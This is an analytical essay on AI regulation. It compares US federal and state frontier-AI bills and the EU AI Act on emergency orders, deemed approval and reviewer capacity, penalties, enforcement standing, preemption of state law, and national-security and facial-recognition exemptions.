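Time limits on an order force officials to review the facts again and prevent a temporary measure from becoming a permanent ban through neglect. However, a model doesn't become safer just because 90 days have passed, and each renewal takes staff time and gives the developer a new order to challenge. On balance, the 90-day limit in the FRONTIER Act seems to weaken enforcement only slightly. The order must state what would lead to its withdrawal, so a renewal should mostly involve checking whether the developer has met those conditions. The limit would seriously weaken enforcement only if the department had too few people to do the checking, since the order would then lapse by default.

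### Approval before release

Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which private verification organisations assess models and a regulator in the Commerce Department oversees the process. The SAFE AI Act comes close to requiring a licence, since models would have to meet government standards and the Secretary could block a release.

A licence that applies only to release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. A rule against unapproved releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do cover development and internal use. A licensing law needs either a second approval at an earlier stage or an emergency power alongside the licence.

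Some bills look like licensing laws but require much less. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over the information requested. The bill gives the department no express power to refuse a model because of its test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had failed the tests. Congress would have the results and could pass another law, but only after the release.

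| Text | Status of the model while officials decide | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Available until a court rules | A federal court, on a petition from Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Available until an order, then suspended during the dispute | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Available until an order that follows an incident | Department of Homeland Security |
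| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Unavailable until the developer joins the testing programme | Department of Energy, for refusal to cooperate |
| American AI Security Act | Unavailable for up to 60 days, then available by default | NSA, if it finishes its review in time |
| MONITOR Act | Unavailable until approval | Commerce regulator |

### Deemed approval and the number of reviewers

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its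 deadline, the developer could release the model.

Deemed approval treats a regulator's missed deadline as consent, so its effect depends almost entirely on the regulator's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that approval requirements in general bind only in proportion to the agency's capacity. Deemed approval is an attractive concession because it seems to take nothing away from the regulator, which keeps its full power to review. It also answers a real complaint, since a company should not lose a year of sales because an agency is disorganised.

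An invented example shows how quickly the effect can grow. Five developers each submit six models a year, so 30 reviews arrive. Each review takes a team of five specialists the full 60 days, which means that one team can complete six a year. An office of 20 specialists has four teams and completes 24 reviews. The other six models, or 20 per cent, go on sale without a completed review. In general,

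share approved by default = 1 − (reviews completed ÷ reviews arriving)

whenever more reviews arrive than the office can complete.

| Specialists | Reviews arriving per year | Reviews completed | Approved by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 20 | 30 | 24 | 20% |
| 15 | 30 | 18 | 40% |
| 20 | 60 | 24 | 60% |

In the last row, reviews of substantial modifications double the workload. Developers update their models constantly, so the definition of "substantial" could matter more than the length of the deadline.

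Even the office with 25 specialists can keep up only if submissions are evenly spaced, but competitors tend to launch at about the same time. If ten models arrived in the same two months, the office could review five, and the other five would go through by default. A developer that expected a difficult review could choose to submit its model in a busy month.

The figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a sensible agency would review the most dangerous models first and let minor updates lapse. The NSA is also large and could borrow staff from other work. But it can rank models by danger only if it knows something about them before the review begins.

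Without deemed approval, the same shortage produces a queue. The office of 20 would have six models waiting at the end of the first year and 12, or half a year's work, at the end of the second. Delays are expensive for developers, so although a small agency budget suits them under deemed approval, here they want the agency to have enough staff and may even pay for it. Drug companies, for example, accepted fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers.

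American drug law once had the rule that Gottheimer and Lawler propose, with a similar deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an application for the sedative thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency. She found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. Kelsey's success depended on her persistence and on a rule that let her restart the review period. Any AI bill with automatic approval should copy that rule, so that the period begins only when the developer has supplied everything the reviewers need.

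Requiring approval before release can delay products, as it has with new chemicals in the United States. Under a 1976 law, a company could begin making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on every new chemical before production could begin. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that, since the change, the agency had typically completed fewer than 10 per cent of these reviews within 90 days. A similar delay would be serious for an AI developer, whose model may be out of date within a year.

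Review deadlines can do harm even when missing them doesn't result in automatic approval. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline later had more safety problems than those it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the link is plausible because reviewers short of time tend to settle doubts in the applicant's favour.

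Congress could allow a limited release when a review misses its 60-day deadline, as a compromise between making the developer wait and letting it release an unreviewed model without conditions. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service but not publish its weights while the review continued. It would start earning money on time, and the Secretary could still suspend access if reviewers found a danger in the third month.

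## Penalties, who may sue, and the displacement of state law

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order to stop a model would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other breaches would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day and no prison term. A sponsor can bargain over these figures, or over who may sue to collect them, without changing any safety duty. The sponsor can also offer to displace state law, which matters more if the federal penalties turn out to be weak.

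### What the fines amount to

Legislators can set a fine per violation, per day, or as a share of a measure of the company's size, such as turnover. The table compares the maximum fine for one breach over a full year with the finances of a company that only just meets the law's threshold. The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over 36 months, so the comparison uses a third of each figure. The Kill Switch Act's fines come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the three states' fines come from the Future of Privacy Forum.

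| Law or bill | Maximum fine | One breach lasting a year | Compared with a company at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million a day | $365 million | 110% of a large developer's yearly AI spending; 11% of a very large developer's |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 1.1% of a large developer's yearly AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $3.65 billion | 11 times a large developer's yearly AI spending |
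| AI Kill Switch Act, most duties | $2 million a day | $730 million | 146% of yearly revenue from the system |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | $7.3 billion | Almost 15 times yearly revenue from the system |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, if it counts once | 0.2% of yearly revenue |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million per repeat violation | $3 million, if it counts once | 0.6% of yearly revenue |
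| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | 3% of turnover, or more if turnover is below €500 million |

A daily fine is hardest on small companies. A year of the FRONTIER Act's basic fine comes to $365 million, which would exceed the annual AI spending of a developer at the bottom of the large tier. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it would be 1.8 per cent of revenue, and the EU could fine that company $600 million. The EU's maximum fine exceeds a year of the basic American fine once a company's annual revenue passes about $12 billion.

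Fines based on turnover, like revenue thresholds, have little effect on companies with large funds but few sales. The EU could fine a laboratory with $10 billion to spend and no sales at most €15 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a better measure for such companies, the cost of the computing used to train the model. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on computing for a training run would therefore have risked a fine of $100 million for a first violation, whatever its revenue.

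The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to register is too small to deter a large developer. Each large developer must file a statement, which for a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. A laboratory that wanted to hide an investor could refuse to file and pay $3.65 million a year in fines. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the filing, and could also argue that the general fine of $1 million a day applies, because the registration duty is in the same section of the bill. That argument would probably fail, because courts usually let a specific penalty override a general one.

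### What counts as one violation

In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching early. A court could treat the skipped test as a single violation, complete on the day of release. The developer could then owe at most $1 million, too little to deter it even if audits made a penalty certain. If the court instead treats the violation as continuing until the developer runs the test, the fine grows by $1 million a day. With a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, the expected fine passes $50 million after 125 days.

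The July bill makes each day "during which a violation continues" a separate violation, but it doesn't say which violations count as continuing. Government lawyers would argue that a developer is out of compliance with its safety plan for as long as an untested model is on sale. That seems the better reading, though a defendant with $200 million at stake would contest it. One added sentence in the bill could settle this. State laws leave even more open because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, they don't clearly cap a continuing violation at a daily amount. A state might therefore count several violations in one day.

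Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people claim at least $1,000 for each violation, but the legislature left it to judges to decide how to count violations. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a company violates the law every time it scans a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. The hamburger chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery. When a counting rule produces absurd totals, legislators are likely to make a second round of concessions.

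### Cure periods and prison

A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can punish it. Texas's 2025 AI law allows 60 days. The FRONTIER Act normally allows a cure period before an emergency order, but not before an ordinary fine.

California's consumer privacy law originally gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after notice, and in July 2021 the state's Attorney General reported that 75 per cent of the companies he had notified did so in time. That is a good result for violations such as a missing link on a website, but a company with a guaranteed cure period loses nothing by waiting until the state writes to it. The developer in the example could launch without the test, run it within 60 days of a letter from the Attorney General and keep the whole $50 million. A cure period therefore removes almost all of the penalty for skipping a test, though it does little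 harm if it covers only late or incomplete paperwork.

Criminal liability can punish executives personally, whereas a fine on the company falls on its shareholders. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and wilfulness is hard to prove when a decision passed through several committees. After the Enron scandal, Congress made it a crime for executives to certify false accounts. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under that law, won an acquittal in 2005. The U.S. House text reserves prison for wilfully violating an emergency order, or causing someone else to. That is probably the right use of prison, because the order will have specified exactly what the company must stop doing.

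### How two state bills lost their penalties

SB 1047 kept its penalty percentages in the final text, but in August 2024 its author accepted amendments that removed most of the cases in which they would apply. The earlier version would have let the Attorney General seek a fine for a breach that had hurt nobody. The amended bill allowed a fine only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements, which was the bill's only criminal liability, and the new state agency that would have overseen developers.

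Under the amended bill, a developer that skipped its test would have faced no fine as long as nothing went wrong. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the test, but the company would have kept the profit from launching early. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, and after the amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

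There was a serious argument for the change, because SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care", and a company can't be sure what a court will find reasonable before anything has happened. SB 53 resolved this a year later by making the duties more definite and the fines much smaller. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety plan, even if nobody is hurt. The maximum fine is only $1 million, while the amended SB 1047 could have imposed $50 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. But SB 53 allows a fine for a skipped test, which the amended SB 1047 would not have. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores its basic duties.

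New York simply lowered its maximum fines. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's formula gives for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law allows up to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2 per cent of that revenue to 0.2 per cent.

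The amendments also removed a rule in the passed text that barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule may have mattered more than the fines. In exchange, New York's Department of Financial Services can now write regulations under the Act.

### Who may go to court

A fine won't deter developers if the only official who can collect it is unwilling to do so. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state's Attorney General can collect fines. In the EU, only the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports, but not to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

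Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the June draft, defends this sharing of powers on the ground that the federal government then "isn't a single point of failure". A rough calculation supports her. If the US Attorney General would bring a given case with a probability of 50 per cent, and three interested states would each do so with a probability of 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of them sues is

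1 − 0.5 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.83

This overstates the gain, because all four would rely on the same evidence and might hesitate for the same reasons. But politics makes their decisions more independent. Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November 2026, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues, while a Republican administration controls the Justice Department.

The July text weakens this arrangement in several easily missed ways. For example, states opt in "pursuant to" regulations by the Under Secretary, but section 3(e) provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. If the office never does, a state that opted in by letter would face a dispute over whether it could sue. Changing "may" to "shall" and setting a 180-day deadline would remove the doubt.

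Federal cases also take priority. When the US Attorney General sues, a state's case over the same violations stops, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. This protects a company from paying twice for one breach. It would also let an Attorney General friendly to the company block the state's case by suing first and settling for a token sum. Congress could require a judge to hear the states' objections before approving a settlement.

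No state can enforce an emergency order. If a developer defied one and the US Attorney General did nothing, the fine of $10 million a day would have no effect, and the Secretary who issued the order couldn't go to court without the Justice Department. The bill makes an injunction unusually easy to get, because the government doesn't have to show irreparable harm, but the Justice Department would still have to ask for one.

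### Private lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act gives the public no right to sue a developer that violates its duties under the act. It creates only narrow private rights to sue IVOs and to challenge federal restrictions issued outside the emergency procedure. People could still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products under state law.

Letting individuals sue can lead to far more enforcement, as two laws on biometric data show. Texas passed one in 2009 that only its Attorney General can enforce, and the office brought no case under it until it sued Meta in 2022. Illinois let individuals sue under its 2008 law, and they brought many hundreds of cases, including one that Facebook settled for $650 million. Texas eventually got $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but for 13 years companies in Texas had little reason to fear a suit under its law.

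Private suits would do less to enforce laws on frontier models. A developer that skips a test injures nobody at first, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people can sue in federal court only over concrete harm, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. A private right to sue matters far more in a law like Colorado's, where the person refused a job or a loan has suffered the harm and may be the only one who suspects it. Sponsors who trade away private suits therefore give up much more in a bill on automated decisions than in one on catastrophic risk. The exception in frontier-model bills is a whistleblower's right to sue over retaliation, which SB 53 includes.

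### Three ways to displace state law

Federal law sometimes preempts, or displaces, state law even without a clause saying so, because under the US Constitution a state rule gives way if a company can't obey both it and a federal rule. A preemption clause also displaces state rules that a company could obey without breaking federal law. The clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than Congress does, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less.

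The three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal differ in which state laws they would displace. The June draft would have displaced, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reports to government. The version described in Trahan's November summary would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

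| State rule | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter audit requirement passed in 2028 | Void | Void | Stands |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Void | Probably stands | Stands |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material | Probably void | Stands | Stands |
| A law against discrimination in hiring, with or without AI | Stands | Stands | Stands |

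Anthropic's leaked draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects as the July bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### What a court would do with "specifically regulating"

Trahan's office read the June wording narrowly. Its guide said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft makes no such distinction. The draft would have preempted all of these state rules in the same way, whether or not Congress replaced them. For watermarking, the replacement was a voluntary standard.

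Bullock thinks a court would have gone considerably further than the guide. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with similar phrases. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI development. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which only requires a court to check whether the state law names the forbidden subject. He concludes that judges would probably apply a functional test and ask what a state law does in practice.

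The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals too sick to walk, and argued that the ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

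By the same reasoning, a state couldn't keep a rule about training a model from being displaced by presenting it as a rule about releasing one. The June draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A state law would be at risk if a company could realistically comply only by changing that work. Bullock expected the draft to void the Texas ban, Colorado's SB 189, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He was less sure about state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. Idaho's, for example, regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but in practice a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

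He worried more about laws that no state had passed yet. As AI becomes more dangerous, he expects states to adopt rules that would have had no chance of passing in 2026, and the freeze would have blocked them in advance. In a June letter that Broadband Breakfast quotes, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court. Companies could stop some bills without winning every case, because a state with a small legal budget may drop a bill as soon as a trade group threatens to sue.

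Colorado's experience suggests that such pressure works even without a federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mostly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many "important safety and testing requirements".

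### Problems in the July wording

The clause names three subjects, which removes most of the uncertainty that Bullock described. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause does not displace laws protecting minors.

The word "new" is ambiguous, though. It could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, or obligations a state adopts after the federal law. On the second reading, California could argue that SB 53 survives because its duties date from 2025. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that Congress meant to include existing ones, and the summary clearly treats them as covered. But judges who look only at a law's text may give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office.

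The three subjects also differ in breadth. The parts on disclosure and audits concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as coming from frontier models. The part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without mentioning frontier models or catastrophe. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring the developer of a small medical model to report incidents that harmed adult patients, even though that developer would have no federal duty to report anything. Adding the word "frontier" would fix this problem.

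States could still impose safety duties outside the three subjects. California could apparently require developers to test for biological dangers or to be able to shut a model down, but it couldn't make them publish the results, report failures to the state or let an auditor check compliance. It could penalize a breach, but would have only subpoenas and whistleblowers to discover one. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection would be close to the level at which skipping the test is profitable.

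### How a floor would work

Trahan's floor will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. SB 53, for example, is weaker than the federal bill on reporting, since it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, but it requires a safety plan from some companies that the federal bill would leave out. If courts compared the laws as a whole, a developer might persuade a judge that SB 53 was weaker overall and have the entire law displaced. California would lose only its reporting deadline, and keep its wider coverage, if courts compared one provision at a time.

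Older federal laws offer two models for deciding which state laws survive. Medical privacy rules keep state provisions that are "more stringent" and define the phrase in detail, leaving courts to make the comparison. Under a 1999 law on financial privacy, a federal agency decides whether a state's rule gives consumers greater protection. An agency is quicker and more consistent than a series of lawsuits, but an administration that disliked state AI laws could use this power to reject them. A detailed definition, applied one provision at a time, seems safer.

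Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting his own testing and disclosure bill, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed. A bill that caps state standards will therefore have trouble in the next House, whatever Obernolte decides about Trahan's changes.

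### The case for one national standard

Companies that operate in all 50 states object to meeting 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that such conflicts burden small businesses most and that some may withdraw from difficult states. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a related argument from the White House, whose March framework said that states should not govern areas better suited to the federal government.

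Another argument for displacing state law is democratic. Any developer whose models are available in California has to follow California's law, so the state's legislators in effect write rules for companies and users across the country, most of whom can't vote there. Frontier AI also raises national security questions, on which the federal government has expertise and classified information that no state can match.

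CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, so it provides very little evidence about the cost of three frontier laws that bind a handful of rich companies.

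Those three laws are also very similar. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in similar terms. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline. Alan Butler of EPIC argued on the same panel as Schruers that ordinary conflict preemption can handle the rare cases in which a company can't obey both state and federal law. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

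States have also acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present minimum standard into a federal maximum and stop state lawmakers from addressing new harms. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His position is close to the July bill's, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about frontier safety than about the other issues a broad preemption clause would cover.

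The argument for uniformity is strongest for audits. If ten states each licensed their own auditors, a developer would have to open its most sensitive files to ten teams, raising the risk of a leak, and the few qualified experts would repeat each other's work. Duplicating disclosure and incident reports is far less burdensome. Congress could therefore require states to accept a federally licensed audit while leaving them free to demand earlier reports, fuller disclosure or higher fines. This would spare companies the most burdensome duplication, and states would still provide oversight if the federal office were weak.

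### If a court strikes down the federal duties

A ceiling removes state rules on the promise that federal ones will replace them. Companies could then challenge the federal rules in court, and Schruers warned in March that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". The July bill has no severability clause to settle what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part.

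When judges strike down part of a law, they normally save as much of the rest as they can. Under *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the remaining provisions survive unless it is evident that Congress would not have passed them on their own, and the absence of a severability clause doesn't change that presumption. If a court struck down the audit duties in the U.S. House of Representatives text, the states could argue that Congress would never have banned state audits without creating federal ones. They might win, but the litigation could take years, and in the meantime nobody could require an audit.

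The danger depends on why a court strikes down the federal duties. Disclosure rules are vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. A similar ruling against the FRONTIER Act's risk reports would threaten SB 53 too, because the First Amendment also binds the states. Preemption of SB 53 would then matter less than it seems, although it would still stop California from passing a narrower version that met the court's objections.

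A court might strike down the IVO audit system because Congress had given government power to private companies, or because of how the Under Secretary takes office. Those constitutional limits on the federal government don't apply in the same form to Illinois, whose audit law would be valid if the preemption clause didn't block it.

If a court struck down the bill's federal duties, an ordinary severability clause would strengthen the case for keeping the ban on state rules, because such clauses usually provide that the rest of a law stays in force when one part is invalid. The bill needs a clause that restores states' powers over a subject whenever a court prevents the government from enforcing the federal duties on it. The clause should cover temporary injunctions as well as final judgments, since a lawsuit over a federal statute can outlast several generations of AI models. Companies that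 sincerely want one national standard would lose nothing by agreeing to this clause, though a company that hoped to escape both federal and state rules would have a reason to object.

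## Exemptions for national security and policing

Legislators often exempt defence, intelligence and police work from an AI law before they vote on it. Sponsors tend to see this as a small concession, because it leaves the rules for ordinary companies unchanged. It also wins over ministries that could otherwise block the bill. How much it weakens enforcement depends on the clause, because "national-security exemption" can mean four different things.

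### Four clauses with one name

| Clause | What it does | Step of enforcement it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| User exemption | Frees a government body from duties when it uses AI | A binding duty on that body | The supplier's duties |
| Supplier exemption | Frees a company's product when the company sells it for security purposes | Coverage of the product | Whatever the buyer demands by contract |
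| Withholding clause | Lets a company or official keep information back | Learning of a breach, for anyone who doesn't get the information | Full enforcement, if the regulator still gets it |
| Refusal clause | Lets an official turn inspectors away | Learning of a breach, wherever the official chooses | Duties and penalties that nobody can apply at that site |

In the deterrence formula, exemptions for users and suppliers set p, the chance of a penalty, to zero. A clause that withholds information only from the public may barely change p.

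A refusal clause can weaken enforcement considerably even if officials rarely use it. If an official turns inspectors away from two sites out of a hundred, the average chance of detection falls by only 2 per cent. But the official will probably choose the two sites with the most to hide, where the chance falls to zero.

Officials can also keep the test for who is covered secret. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) points out that Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks to define which models it covers, while California, New York and Illinois use published compute thresholds. This does little harm in the order because the scheme it sets up is voluntary. If a binding law did the same, a developer could not work out from the text whether it had any duties, and outsiders could not tell if officials had changed the benchmarks to exempt a company.

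### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the EU AI Act when they are sold or used "exclusively" for defence, military or national security purposes. The exemption covers companies as well as public bodies. If a private contractor builds a targeting system only for an army, neither the contractor nor the army has duties under the Act for that system.

The European Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military systems. National governments, negotiating in the Council, widened the exemption. Late that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise text. ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, objected that the text left it unclear whether the exemption covered systems that a company developed on its own initiative to sell to armies. Under the final wording, it does. The European Parliament's 2023 version exempted only military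 systems, so the addition of national security was a concession to governments in the last round of talks.

Governments had tried almost the same wording before. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces it to a dispute with the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that a government is exempt from EU law on national security grounds only when it acts alone, so EU rules apply if it makes telephone companies store data. In 2021 member states responded by writing an exemption that also covered private companies into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. The Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025, but by then almost the same clause was law in the AI Act.

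Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption may conflict with the Court's case law, which would override the Act. This argument may go too far, because the 2020 judgment interpreted older privacy laws, and a legislature can normally choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. A court could achieve much of the same effect by reading the word "exclusively" strictly.

"Exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption for products with both civil and military uses. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory preamble, helps to apply it. Take a program that matches faces:

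- If the supplier sells it only to an intelligence agency, the Act doesn't apply.
- If the supplier sells it to the agency and to the police, the supplier and the police have duties, but the agency's own use stays exempt.
- If an army lends its exempt program to the police for a festival, the police have to make sure that it complies.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, who says that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is true of the Act's articles. A recital gives fairly clear answers, but it cannot create a duty on its own.

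Vogiatzoglou expects the exemption to matter less in practice than its wording suggests, since a separate product for security agencies alone might not be profitable. This seems plausible for ordinary software, but less so for companies that never meant to sell to civilians. Helsing, a German maker of military AI, was valued at about €12 billion in 2025 with armed forces as its customers.

The exemption does less to weaken the rules on frontier models. Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", while a frontier developer's duties concern general-purpose "models". A company that sells its model to the public therefore keeps those duties even if an army also buys it.

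A larger weakness is that the exemption applies without anyone having to claim it. The Act requires no certificate, register entry or notice to a regulator, so an authority that might dispute the exemption may never hear of the system. The boundary of national security is also vague. The Court separates it from ordinary public security by how serious and specific the threat is, yet terrorism can fall into either category. Civil society groups fear that governments will extend the exemption to border control. Several European governments have already invoked national security over Pegasus, spyware that infected the phones of journalists and politicians.

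The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a similar exemption in its 2024 convention on AI. Article 3 leaves out national defence entirely. For national security, a state is "not required" to apply the convention, but its activities must still respect international law, including its human rights obligations. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. Under that older treaty, people harmed by a European state's security service can still take their case to the court in Strasbourg. The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed the AI convention but do not answer to that court, so nobody enforces the human rights condition on their national security activities.

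### The ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, but allows exceptions. These systems compare the faces or other physical features of passers-by with a database, at a distance and without significant delay, usually through live facial recognition on street cameras. The Act has no general exemption for the police, and Article 5 is the clearest enacted case of bargaining over a prohibition.

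| | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Suspects the police may look for | 32 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years | None | 16 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least 4 years |
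| Authorisation in an emergency | During or after use | Not applicable | Request within 24 hours |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as a high-risk use | Banned unless a court authorises it for a serious crime | Allowed as a high-risk use, with some authorisation rules |

The final text is a large concession to interior ministries compared with the Parliament's version, but it is stricter than the Commission's draft in almost every row. The Parliament probably got these improvements because it started from a complete ban.

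The police may use live identification only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- finding a suspect in one of the 16 types of offence, which include murder, rape and armed robbery but also environmental crime.

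These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them. This national opt-in is one of the better parts of the compromise, because the ban stays complete wherever a parliament does nothing. A state can also allow only some of the exceptions. However, under protocols to the EU treaties, these rules do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

Where national law allows the practice, the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected. They must also notify two regulators of each use, but the notice leaves out sensitive operational details.

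These safeguards are fairly demanding, but the exceptions make violations harder to detect. Under a complete ban, a working facial recognition camera is evidence of a breach. If the police are allowed to own the equipment, an outsider cannot tell whether they are using it to search for a kidnapper or a protester. Regulators would have to compare the system's logs with the authorisations, and few people outside the police can check those records.

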